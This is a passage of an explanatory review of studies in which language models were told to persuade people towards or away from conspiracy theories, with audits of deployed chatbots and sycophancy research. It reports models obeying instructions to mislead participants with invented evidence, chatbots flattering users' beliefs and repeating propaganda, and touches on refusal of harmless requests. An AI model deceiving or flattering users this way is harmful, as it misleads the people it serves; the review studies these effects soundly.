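Anthropic's rules for customers address the subject more directly. An earlier version of its usage policy prohibited customers from creating conspiratorial narratives that target a specific group, individual or entity, and from spreading deceptive information about them. As of May 2026, the policy had a provision on misinformation, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), a record by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. In Study 4, Claude Opus 4.6 argued for many theories that accuse a government, company or agency of serious wrongdoing, which the earlier wording would appear to cover.

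This is less contradictory than it looks, because a usage policy sets rules for customers and doesn't directly determine what a model will do. Anthropic could enforce the policy by watching for abuse and closing accounts, but it would have to notice the abuse first, and a few thousand conversations about chemtrails may not stand out among millions. Anthropic's published principles for training its models, as Kowal and colleagues quote them, oppose support for "illegal, violent, or unethical behavior" and don't mention persuasion.

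Under Google's guidelines, Gemini shouldn't produce factual errors that could cause significant real-world harm. Gemini 3 Pro usually argued for the conspiracy theory, mostly with false claims. Whether this broke the rule depends on the theory, since false beliefs about vaccines can kill people but those about Area 51 probably don't.

### Why the line is hard to draw

If a developer trained its models never to argue for a conspiracy theory, they couldn't help a novelist write a convincing crank or give a teacher a strong case for students to rebut. Costello and colleagues also couldn't have run their experiments with such models. According to thezvi's list of the rules in the Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion and states that no topic is off limits outside a few fixed boundaries.

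If a model allows requests framed as fiction or role play, people with other motives can use the same framing, as Gemini's results on health disinformation illustrate. ChatGPT and Claude refused those requests too, so the framing doesn't always work. But the researchers tested only requests for disinformation, so they didn't measure how often ChatGPT and Claude also refuse harmless requests, such as a screenwriter's. A chatbot that refused everything would have achieved the same perfect score.

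Intent is easier to judge when it is clear who will read the result. A novelist who asks for a monologue knows that it is fiction. Participants in the bunking studies had given their honest opinions and had no way to know that the model had been instructed to mislead them. A rule against deceiving the user would allow the novelist's request and stop covert bunking, but it wouldn't stop anyone from asking for a persuasive article and posting it elsewhere.

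Such a rule still requires the model to judge what is true. MK Ultra was a conspiracy theory before it was a documented fact, and a model that refused to argue for anything its developer considered false would have refused to argue that the program existed. The theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, a common topic in the bunking studies, is still disputed. The truth constraint in Study 3 partly avoids this problem because it restricts the evidence a model may use but not the conclusions it may argue for. However, a model under this constraint can still mislead people with statements that are each true.

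### Models released since Study 4

No published study appears to have repeated the bunking experiment or the APE with the successors to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and the other models in Study 4. The nearest test is *DeflectBench* (2026), which measures whether models will write rhetorical fallacies on request. Of its four models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused most requests, and the other two refused almost none.

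Claude and GPT-5.5 tended to refuse the same requests. When Claude complied, it almost always named the fallacy it was using or added a disclaimer, and about a quarter of its answers contained disclaimers that seriously weakened the argument. GPT-5.5 produced fallacies without either kind of warning more than 40 times as often as Claude did. In one set of prompts, Claude appeared to refuse outright when the claim at issue was true and to comply with disclaimers when the claim was debatable.

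Warning the reader is a compromise between refusing and complying, and it suits a student who wants to learn how bad arguments work. It offers less protection against a deployer who wants to mislead people, since a few lines of code could remove the warning before anyone saw it. Writing a fallacy is also a smaller thing to ask of a model than lying to somebody for ten messages. The results suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI have kept some guardrails on dishonest argument, but the results don't show whether Claude Opus 4.7 would still bunk as readily as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

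## Can the false belief be undone, and do people pass it on?

Everyone in the bunking groups went through a corrective debrief before leaving the survey, so the researchers could measure how much a correction reduced the new belief. In Study 1, belief in the conspiracy theory they had discussed fell 19.2 points from its peak after the first chat and ended 5.8 points below where it started. In Study 2, it fell 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below where it started. Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the bunking.

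However, the corrective chat did not leave people as sceptical as debunking did. People who heard the false case and then its rebuttal ended with belief about 6 points higher in Study 1, and about 10 points higher in Study 2, than people who heard only the case against the theory. Some of the bunking's effect may have lasted. Or the corrective chat may have been less persuasive, since the second model only had to rebut the first model's false claims, while the debunking model made the strongest case it could. Researchers could test these explanations by having the debunking model talk to people who had just been bunked.

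In Study 4, the researchers also gave the corrective chat to the debunking group, fixing an ethical problem with the earlier studies. Those participants remained less convinced of their theory after the second chatbot had corrected the first one's errors. The effect of debunking therefore doesn't seem to depend on invented evidence, unless there was little of it to correct. Belief in the bunking group came back down, as in the earlier studies. GPT-4o made the corrections in all four studies, including those for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4, which are newer and had raised belief more than GPT-4o did. A model apparently doesn't have to be as persuasive as the one it is correcting.

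But the corrector had advantages that would be rare outside an experiment. It had the full transcript, so it could answer the specific claims the participant had read, and it did so within minutes, when participants already knew that the AI had probably misled them. Someone misled by a chatbot at home might instead come across an article about chemtrails a month later that doesn't mention the chatbot's claim about barium in air samples.

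The third rating also covered only the focal conspiracy. In Study 1, bunking had raised belief in other conspiracy theories that the chat didn't discuss. Participants answered questions about those theories before and after the first chat but not after the correction, so the correction may not have reversed that increase.

### How corrections usually fare

Psychologists have long known that people keep relying on a false claim after it has been corrected, which is called the continued influence effect. Someone who learns that a fire wasn't arson may still suspect the owner until they hear that faulty wiring caused it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) explains that a correction works better if it comes with a coherent alternative explanation to replace the false one. The second chatbot did this in the chemtrails conversation by explaining that the trails people see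 in the sky are contrails.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest that corrections are weaker when time has passed since the false claim, when people have heard it repeatedly, when it came from a source they trust, and when they have come up with their own reasons for believing it. The last condition applied to the bunking studies, because participants wrote down their reasons for believing the theory before the chat began. The others mostly didn't, although participants trusted AI more after the first chat than before it. Corrections tend to be stronger when they are detailed and when they come from whoever made the false claim. Participants in the bunking studies got a detailed correction from what may have looked to them like the same AI.

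Walter and Murphy's meta-analysis of attempts to correct misinformation, *How to Unring the Bell*, found that misinformation already circulating is harder to correct than misinformation invented for a study. The bunking studies contained both kinds. The theories were already circulating, some for decades, but the model made up some of its evidence on the spot, and participants had no other reason to believe that part.

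Walter and Murphy also found that rebuttals work better than warnings given in advance. The bunking studies fit this finding, though they weren't designed to test it. The consent form told every participant that information in the study might not be accurate, and bunking still worked.

Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work in general. In *Reply to*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their earlier meta-analysis against critics who argue that corrections of false beliefs about science do work. The meta-analysis found that such corrections were unsuccessful on average, with a small positive effect that was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Compared with that result, a correction that removes an entire effect is unusually strong, probably in part because of the favourable timing and the transcript.

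#### Is it enough to tell people they were misled?

The corrective debrief combined a written disclosure with a rebuttal, and the bunking studies can't show which was responsible for its effect. An experiment on shopping suggests that disclosure alone may not do much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. Most of them didn't know that the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored books, 61.2 per cent of its users chose one, compared with 22.4 per cent of those using the search page.

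Participants then chose between keeping the book and taking a dollar. The researchers told them which books had been sponsored and let them choose again. Among people the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points. Only about a third had chosen the book at first, but most of them still kept it.

The comparison suggests that people don't discard a conclusion just because they learn that somebody steered them to it. But a book recommendation isn't a false claim, and someone who likes the look of a novel has no reason to stop liking it because the seller had a motive. People may need a reason to think a conclusion is wrong, which the rebuttal gave them in the bunking studies. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some bunked participants to read the disclosure alone, then giving them the rebuttal afterwards.

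### How long would the belief last without a correction?

No study appears to have tracked how long belief in a conspiracy theory lasts after a model has induced it, since that would mean leaving people misled. Research on other beliefs has a similar gap. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots with 1,035 participants, measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation.

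The nearest evidence comes from the experiment in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), in which a chatbot questioned people about a filmed robbery. The robbers arrived on foot, but the chatbot praised the attention to detail of anyone who accepted that they came by car. People who had talked to the chatbot gave the false answer to 36.4 per cent of the misleading questions that day and 36.8 per cent a week later, when they were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was.

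The false memories may not be as permanent as that suggests, because the control group's errors nearly doubled over the same week, from 10.8 to 20.4 per cent. The gap between the groups, which is the best measure of the chatbot's effect, shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16. Each group also had only about 50 people.

Follow-ups of other kinds of persuasion have had very different results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* recontacted people a month after they had discussed a British policy with GPT-4o. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, whose models had beaten champion debaters, had 2,782 of their participants rate the same policies again. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested about 50 people on moral judgments after two weeks. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) studied conversations in which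 an AI tutor corrected common misconceptions.

| What the AI had changed | Time since the chat | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| False memories (Chan and colleagues) | 1 week | About 60 per cent of the gap with the control group |
| Moral judgments (*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*) | 2 weeks | A detectable effect |
| Political attitudes (*Levers*) | 1 month | 36 to 42 per cent of the effect |
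| Belief in common myths (*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*) | 2 months | Part of the effect, with the AI's early lead over a textbook shrinking |
| Belief in conspiracy theories, after debunking (Costello and colleagues, 2024) | 2 months | All of the effect |
| Political attitudes (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5 to 10 months | 14 per cent of the effect (12.9 points down to 1.9) |

If belief in a conspiracy theory faded as political attitudes do, the 11.9-point rise in Study 2 would shrink to between four and five points after a month and to less than two after ten months. If it lasted as the effects of debunking do, the rise would not shrink at all. Either outcome is plausible. A person who has just come to suspect the government of spraying chemicals will hear little in ordinary life to support the idea, and may forget the details. But they may also go looking for more, and many websites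 and groups would supply it. The effects of debunking may last because debunking gives people a reason to dismiss such material when they see it again.

The long follow-up also helps answer the objection that participants only pretend to change their minds to please the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness is unlikely to explain an effect still detectable months later. But the follow-up wasn't preregistered, and it measured opinions on policy, which people can change without coming to believe anything false.

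### How the researchers measured sharing

A conspiracy theory does more damage if the people who come to believe it pass it on. Costello and colleagues couldn't ethically persuade people to publish conspiracy theories, so in Study 4 they asked for mock posts. Before the chat, the 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their focal conspiracy as they naturally would online, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it publicly. After the chat, they wrote and rated a second post reflecting their current view, and rated the first one again.

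Five language models from different companies rated each post's stance from 0 (argues against the theory) to 100 (argues for it), without being told whether the writer had been in the bunking or the debunking group. The researchers used the median of the five ratings, and gave a neutral 50 to the roughly 9 per cent of responses that were off topic or in which the participant declined to write a post.

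The preregistered measure weights the stance by the stated likelihood of sharing, because a post that nobody publishes has no effect on anyone else. It subtracts 50 from the stance, so that posts against the theory come out negative, and multiplies the result by the likelihood as a fraction. Suppose someone writes a post with a stance of 80 and is 70 per cent likely to share it, then after debunking writes one with a stance of 30 and is 40 per cent likely to share it. Their scores are

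(80 − 50) × 0.7 = 21 before the chat and (30 − 50) × 0.4 = −8 after it,

which is a shift of 29 points away from the conspiracy theory on a scale that runs from −50 to 50.

To check the ratings, one of the researchers scored 150 posts by hand without seeing the models' scores or the participants' groups. The hand scores differed from the models' by 11 points on average, and they agreed 87 per cent of the time on whether a post was for or against the theory. One coder from the research team is a weak check on five models, even on a sample designed to be difficult for them. But since neither the models nor the coder knew who had been bunked, mistakes would tend to add noise to both groups' results and are unlikely to have created a difference between them.

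### What people would post

The researchers present most of their results using a simpler measure than the one they preregistered. They count someone as willing to share a pro-conspiracy post, meaning one that argues for the theory, if the person rates the likelihood of sharing it above 50, and they count anti-conspiracy posts the same way. They report that the preregistered measure gives the same overall pattern.

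After debunking, the proportion of people willing to share a pro-conspiracy post fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share an anti-conspiracy post rose by 22.2 points. Bunking changed these proportions much less.

| Group | Willing to share a pro-conspiracy post | Willing to share an anti-conspiracy post |
|---|---|---|
| Debunking, all four models | −23.9 points | +22.2 points |
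| Bunking, Claude Opus 4.6 | +8.8 (not significant) | −5.5 |
| Bunking, Grok 4 | +8.5 (not significant) | No significant fall |
| Bunking, Gemini 3 Pro | +4.1 (not significant) | No significant fall |
| Bunking, GPT-5.2 | −20.8 | Significant rise |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory when told to promote it, so people who talked to it wrote posts much like those of the debunking group. The other three models moved belief by about 20 points on average in each direction, but their arguments for the theory had no statistically significant effect on pro-conspiracy posts.

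The results for Claude and Grok narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057 and 0.061) with only about 160 people in each group, so bunking probably does make some people more willing to post in favour of a conspiracy theory. There is stronger evidence that debunking changes what people would post by much more than bunking does.

#### Why the paper gives two ratios

Costello and colleagues put the size of this difference at roughly 3 to 1 among conversations in which the model followed its instructions, and at 28 to 1 among all conversations. The gap between these ratios comes mostly from GPT-5.2, as the simpler figures show. The average rise in pro-conspiracy posts among the other three models is

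(8.8 + 8.5 + 4.1) / 3 ≈ 7.1 points,

and 23.9 is about 3.4 times that. With GPT-5.2 included, the average is

(8.8 + 8.5 + 4.1 − 20.8) / 4 ≈ 0.15 points,

because its fall almost exactly cancels the other models' rises. Dividing 23.9 by a number so close to zero gives a ratio of about 160, so on this measure the result is even more lopsided than the researchers' 28 to 1. A ratio like this can change enormously when one model behaves slightly differently, and replacing GPT-5.2 with a more obedient model would bring it down to something like three. The lower ratio is therefore the better guide to how bunking compares with debunking when a model does as it is told.

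### Why people might believe a theory and not post it

Costello and colleagues think the most likely explanation is caution. Earlier research suggests that most people don't want to share inaccurate content and that sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. Someone whose belief rises from 50 to 70 may find the theory plausible but still not want to defend it in front of friends and colleagues. Not posting is safer, so doubting a theory may be enough to stop someone from sharing it, even when suspecting it is true isn't enough to make them start.

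In support of this, debunking kept its advantage even among people whose belief had not moved towards the AI's side at all. Some of them presumably still believed the theory as much as before, but had learned that there were strong arguments against it and were less keen to endorse it in public. Changes in belief were also only moderately correlated with changes in sharing (0.41 after bunking and 0.34 after debunking), so they account for less than a fifth of the differences between people in how much their sharing changed.

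The finding goes against the common view that people readily share false information when it suits them. But the experiment didn't separate concern for reputation from other motives, and two features of the data may have contributed to the asymmetry.

The first is that debunking produced very large changes in belief more often. In Study 1, 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more after debunking, compared with 7 per cent after bunking, and Study 4 showed the same tendency. A small change in belief may not alter which side a post takes, but a change of 40 points usually will. This can't account for the people whose belief didn't move.

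The other possibility is that many participants' first posts leaned towards the theory and few opposed it, because participants chose theories they found partly credible. At least 24 per cent must have been willing to share a pro-conspiracy post beforehand, because the proportion later fell by 23.9 points. If few people had first written an anti-conspiracy post, bunking could not reduce the number of such posts by much, while debunking could increase it a lot. The belief ratings didn't have this problem, because the researchers had selected people near the middle of the scale.

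### Nobody posted anything

Participants only said what they would do. Costello and colleagues cite studies in which such statements helped predict behaviour on social media. In one, headlines that survey takers said they would share also tended to get more shares on Twitter. That result shows that surveys can identify which headlines will spread, but it doesn't show whether a particular person will post what they said they would.

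Surveys may also systematically overstate how much people share on real platforms, according to *Yourfeed* (2022), which describes a mock social media feed for experiments. In *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025), researchers asked people whether they would donate their social media data to science, then invited the same people to do so nine months later. The correlation between their answers and their actions was 0.28. Donating data is a much bigger request than writing a post, so people's answers about posting probably predict their behaviour better than this.

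If people exaggerate their willingness to post equally after bunking and after debunking, the difference between the two groups should remain. The researchers use a similar argument against the idea that participants were trying to please them. Such participants should have changed what they said they would post as readily as what they said they believed, and after bunking they mostly didn't. But admitting to a researcher that you would spread a conspiracy theory is more embarrassing than saying you would post a correction, so people may have under-reported their willingness after bunking. In real life, some of them would be posting anonymously or to a group that already agreed with them, which may be less embarrassing.

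The models in Study 4 also argued only about whether the theory was true, with no instruction to get anyone to post about it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the models did ask for action, and they raised the proportion of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. This fits the gap between belief and sharing in Study 4, but it also means that weak effects on sharing may be a poor guide to the effects of a chatbot instructed to make people share.

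## Are chatbots spreading conspiracy theories outside experiments?

A chatbot can promote a conspiracy theory in three ways. Its operator can instruct it to, as the researchers did in the bunking studies. A user can ask for the case in favour of a theory, or a question that takes the theory for granted. Or the chatbot can agree with what the user already believes, because models tend to flatter people and go along with them, which researchers call sycophancy.

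In the bunking studies, the model always acted on an operator's instructions. Costello and colleagues warn that if companies told the models behind search engines, tutors or companion apps to mislead people, many of the models would comply and probably succeed. But participants in Study 1 also found the bunking model more collaborative than the debunking model, rating it 0.83 against 0.41 on a scale from −2 (adversarial) to 2 (collaborative). Some of bunking's effect may therefore come from the model agreeing with what people already half believed, though the researchers can't tell how much.

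Evidence about chatbots in ordinary use comes mostly from audits, in which journalists or researchers type in questions and grade the answers. An audit measures what a chatbot writes. Measuring whether the answers changed anyone's beliefs would also require surveying the people who read them.

### A chatbot marketed as uncensored

The makers of the chatbot Uncensored AI promise "unfiltered information" on controversial topics. Thomas and Schumann (2026), in the Euronews report *Uncensored AI*, describe a study of the chatbot by NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. NewsGuard found it claiming that Israeli agents killed Charlie Kirk, that Donald Trump staged attempts on his own life, and that the 2020 American presidential election was rigged. Conservative influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X posted screenshots of these answers to support the theories.

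Euronews's fact-checkers then questioned the chatbot themselves, and it usually answered with conspiracy theories. It denied the Holocaust and called the Great Replacement, the theory that elites are deliberately replacing Europeans with immigrants, a "documented policy". When the fact-checkers repeated a question, they sometimes got a more careful answer. The company did not respond to Euronews, so it is unclear whether it instructed the chatbot to favour conspiracy theories or only removed a model's guardrails. The chatbot swore and called doubters "sheep", which suggests that somebody gave it instructions, at least about tone.

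The influencers' followers saw a single answer, presented as the opinion of a machine with no stake in the matter. NewsGuard writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that it has observed people with an agenda using chatbots this way, asking leading questions and then citing the answers to make a false claim look credible. Russian state media have done the same with screenshots of ChatGPT, according to NewsGuard's *Reports*.

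Neither NewsGuard nor Euronews measured whether the followers believed the screenshots. The bunking studies are a poor guide to this, because their participants discussed their own doubts at length. The influencers also have less reason than the participants in Study 4 to be cautious about posting, because their followers expect such posts.

### Governments and owners

An earlier Euronews test of Alice, a chatbot made by the Russian company Yandex, was closer to the situation in the bunking studies. According to Thomas and Schumann, Alice refused to answer questions in English, mostly refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers in Ukrainian, and mainly repeated pro-Kremlin disinformation in Russian, including about the war in Ukraine. In August 2026, NewsGuard reported that seven leading Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53 per cent of the time.

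Answers like these don't prove that an operator gave instructions, because a model also absorbs the slant of the text it learns from and searches. NewsGuard found that leading chatbots spread pro-China falsehoods 33 per cent of the time when it wrote to them in Mandarin, compared with 24 per cent in English, presumably because state-sponsored material makes up so much of the Mandarin-language media.

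A chatbot's answers don't always match its owner's views, either. The chatbot on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform, drew mostly on right-wing outlets such as Fox News, according to *'Out of place'*, an article on the left-leaning news site AlterNet. It still answered that certified results showed Joe Biden won the 2020 election, which Trump denies. But choosing a chatbot's sources gives an owner weaker control than direct instructions, which most of the models in Study 4 obeyed.

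### What mainstream chatbots answer

Most people use chatbots that have not been set up to promote conspiracy theories. One audit asked six AI products, including two versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Grok, about nine such theories. Five were old and thoroughly debunked, and four concerned breaking news. The questions, listed in *Supplementary Materials for "Just Asking Questions"*, range from neutral ones ("What are chemtrails?") to ones that assume the theory is true ("Why did the CIA kill John F. Kennedy?"). The answers varied markedly by chatbot and theory. Guardrails seemed strongest against racism and on national traumas such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

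NewsGuard's regular audits cover false claims in the news, only some of which are conspiracy theories. The auditors take ten false claims and write three prompts for each: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around guardrails (Euronews, 2025). Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of answers containing false information rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent a year later. Over the same year, the share for Google's Gemini rose from 7 to 17 per cent. Inflection's chatbot had the highest share in 2025, at 57 per cent.

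With ten claims and three prompts, each chatbot gives only 30 answers. Gemini's rise is therefore the difference between

2 / 30 ≈ 7 per cent and 5 / 30 ≈ 17 per cent,

or three more bad answers. The average over all ten chatbots rests on about 300 answers and is more reliable, but chatbots had also changed how they handled such questions. In 2024, most of them declined to answer many questions about news and politics, whereas in 2025 they answered every prompt. They became more useful and more often wrong at the same time. In a later audit, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims a little more than 28 per cent of the time. The claims are new each time, so the fall from 35 per cent may not mean that chatbots improved.

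A third of the test's prompts are malicious ones that an ordinary user wouldn't write. NewsGuard defends including them by saying that some real users want a chatbot to confirm what they think, and others want help producing propaganda. That is a fair reason to run the test, but including these prompts makes the headline figure overstate how often a person with an honest question gets a false answer.

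Two other tests come closer to ordinary use. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots neutrally worded questions about claims circulating online. It counted 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, most of the models it asked said an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window was real. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles.

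The public broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average. When the reporters asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot corrected the false premise. Unlike the other audits, NPR's also compared the chatbots with what people would otherwise use. Chatbots did better than ordinary search results, and the AI summaries that appear above those results did worse.

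Mainstream chatbots sometimes repeat propaganda because they find it on the web. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, according to NewsGuard. In an audit NewsGuard published in 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's falsehoods 33 per cent of the time. When NewsGuard later asked Claude about pro-Kremlin falsehoods as a typical user would, Claude repeated them in 15 per cent of its answers, citing Russian state-affiliated media every time. Propagandists may therefore be able to influence a chatbot they don't operate by filling the web with material for it to cite.

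None of these audits measured beliefs. Someone who reads one false sentence in an answer about a picture of an aircraft may not remember it, let alone change their mind.

### Would anyone talk to a propaganda chatbot?

The bunking studies may exaggerate the danger because they paid people to sit through the conversation. A propagandist would have to attract people to a chatbot, get them to explain what they are unsure about, and keep them reading through dozens of claims, whereas a video or social media post only has to appear in somebody's feed. Even if each conversation is very persuasive, the total effect will be small if hardly anybody has one.

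This objection is strong against a propagandist who has no audience yet, but weak against whoever controls a chatbot that people already use. ChatGPT had reached 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). If only one in 10,000 of them asked about a conspiracy theory in a given week, that would be 90,000 people, more than 20 times as many as took part in all four bunking studies. On X, users consult Grok publicly by tagging it under a post and asking whether the post is true. They called on it 2.3 million times during part of June 2025, according to Al Jazeera figures cited in CJID's *AI Chatbots and the Spread of Disinformation Part 1*, and everyone reading the thread could see each answer.

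A company might not lose users if its popular chatbot misled them. In Study 1, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after bunking, compared with 0.37 after debunking. Costello and colleagues conclude that a company could mislead the public this way without damaging trust in AI. However, they measured trust before telling participants about the deception, and journalists who test popular chatbots might well expose a company that tried this.

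It is also uncertain whether a popular chatbot's users would be as easy to persuade as paid participants. When the researchers pooled all four studies, attitudes towards AI best predicted how much people changed their beliefs. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, by about five points for each standard deviation of trust, while people who used AI often changed them less, by about four. Regular users of a popular chatbot probably also trust AI more, so the two effects may roughly cancel out. Many of them would also ask only one question, and in the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues, a bare answer was much less persuasive than a conversation.

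### Chatbots that agree with the user

A chatbot that strengthens whatever its user already believes could reinforce a conspiracy theory without any operator or propagandist being involved. Several recent experiments have tested whether agreeable chatbots strengthen users' existing beliefs, but none of them concerned conspiracy theories.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In the first, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, participants discussed gun control with an agreeable or a less agreeable version of GPT-4o. The second used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The researchers concluded that agreeable chatbots make people's attitudes more extreme and make them overconfident. But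 Conlon and Schwardmann point out that ordinary models had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments. Attitudes shifted only sometimes, and only with versions that the researchers had deliberately made agreeable or disagreeable.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people recalled a real personal conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. People who talked to the agreeable version were less willing to repair the relationship. That version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so the result may apply to chatbots people already use. However, there was no group without a chatbot, so the researchers can't tell whether the agreeable version made people more stubborn or the other version made them more conciliatory.

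In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) found that an unmodified chatbot made people more confident in wrong guesses. They adapted a classic psychology task in which people try to discover a hidden rule, and usually look for examples that fit their first guess instead of ones that might refute it. Some of the 557 participants got help from a chatbot set up to confirm their guess, and others from an ordinary GPT model. The two chatbots raised confidence in wrong guesses by about the same amount.

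Even a perfectly logical person can go wrong in this way. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a simulation whose users revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Suppose that such a user thinks a theory is 50 per cent likely, and that a chatbot mentions five facts, each 1.5 times as likely to come up if the theory is true as if it is false. The odds in favour of the theory become

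1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1, or a probability of about 88 per cent.

That is the right conclusion if the chatbot picked its facts impartially. If it chose facts to please the user, it would have found five either way, and the user should have stayed at 50. In the simulation, users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic became falsely certain much less often, but still more often than users of a chatbot that made things up without trying to please them.

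In the largest experiment on real choices, by contrast, people who discussed a decision with a chatbot ended up closer together than people who hadn't, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people decisions of the kind economists study, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which was clearly sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the effect, but even then it did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82 per cent had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

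Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a flattering chatbot mentions things the user hadn't considered. This may also explain why their result differs from that of the hidden-rule experiment. In that experiment, participants learned about the rule only from examples, so a chatbot that supplied confirming ones gave them little evidence that could prove them wrong. A chatbot discussing investments can offer a lot of other useful information.

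A conversation about chemtrails has something in common with both. The model has learned plenty of evidence against the theory and may well mention it, as ordinary chatbots usually did in NPR's test. But the user chooses the questions, and someone who asks only about metals in rainwater may hear little about how contrails form. Researchers could test which matters more by having believers discuss their theory with an ordinary chatbot that hasn't been told to persuade them, then comparing their ratings with those of believers who talked about something else.

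## What follows if persuasion works whether or not the conclusion is true?

A convincing argument is normally a sign that its conclusion is true, but not if the persuader could have argued the opposite just as convincingly. Scott Alexander described this problem with human arguers in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He wrote that if somebody had a good argument that mainstream historians were wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he would agree that it made complete sense and then refuse to change his mind, because he knew that a false argument could convince him as easily as a true one.

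The bunking experiments suggest that being persuaded by a chatbot is not evidence that its conclusion is true. In the first two studies by Costello and colleagues, a model moved undecided people about as far towards a conspiracy theory when arguing for it as away from it when arguing against it, and nearly all the theories were false. People had little means of telling whether the model was arguing for a true conclusion or a false one.

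Nearly all the theories were false, so most people whom the model talked out of one still ended up closer to the truth. But this depended on the researchers, who had told the model which side to take.

### How far should a listener move?

Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the argument exact. The odds on a claim after hearing an argument for it are

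odds before × (chance of hearing the argument if the claim is true ÷ chance of hearing it if the claim is false).

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Someone who thinks a theory is 50 per cent likely gives it odds of 1 to 1. If they take the model's argument to be 1.75 times likelier if the theory is true, the odds become 1.75 to 1, which is a probability of

1.75 / (1.75 + 1) ≈ 63.6 per cent.

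This rise of 13.6 points matches the average effect of bunking in Study 1. The match is only an illustration, because participants started at 55 on average and a slider rating isn't exactly a probability.

Now suppose the listener knows how the study worked. The model was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and it was about equally convincing either way. The listener was as likely to hear a good case for the theory if it was false as if it was true, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds stay at 1 to 1, so the listener should still think the theory is 50 per cent likely.

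The participants didn't know this, and their reaction may have been reasonable given what they did know. Suppose chatbots argue for the true side of a question a share s of the time. Someone then hears a case for a theory with probability s if it is true and 1 − s if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is s / (1 − s). A ratio of 1.75 implies that s is about 0.64. A person who moves from 50 to 63.6 per cent is therefore acting as if the chatbot argues for the true side about 64 per cent of the time, which is a modest level of trust. Someone who also started at 50 per cent but expected the chatbot to be on the true side 90 per cent of the time should have moved to 90.

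On this view, the participants weren't especially gullible. They gave the model some of the trust that is reasonable with a chatbot nobody has told to mislead, but that trust was a mistake here because this model had been told to.

*Just the facts* found evidence, by about 6.5 to 1, that warning people about the AI's aim made no difference. This doesn't show that people ignore Bayes's rule, because someone who openly tries to persuade you may still believe what they are saying, and the warning didn't mention that the researchers could have told the same model to argue the opposite.

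### Can listeners tell which side they are getting?

The likelihood ratio is exactly 1 only if a case for a false conclusion is indistinguishable from a case for a true one. The average effects were close. In Study 1, bunking moved people 1.5 points further than debunking, with a confidence interval from 1.0 point less to 4.0 points more. In Study 2, it moved them 1.0 point less, with an interval from 3.6 points less to 1.7 points more. These results rule out a large advantage for either side among undecided people, but not a small one.

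The two kinds of case differed more in their content, at least for someone able to check it. Suppose a listener looks up one of the claims that the standard GPT-4o made in Study 2 and finds that it is false. The fact-check rated 22.8 per cent of its bunking claims as false and 4.5 per cent of its debunking claims. If the listener previously thought the model equally likely to be on either side, the chance that it is bunking is now

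22.8 / (22.8 + 4.5) ≈ 84 per cent.

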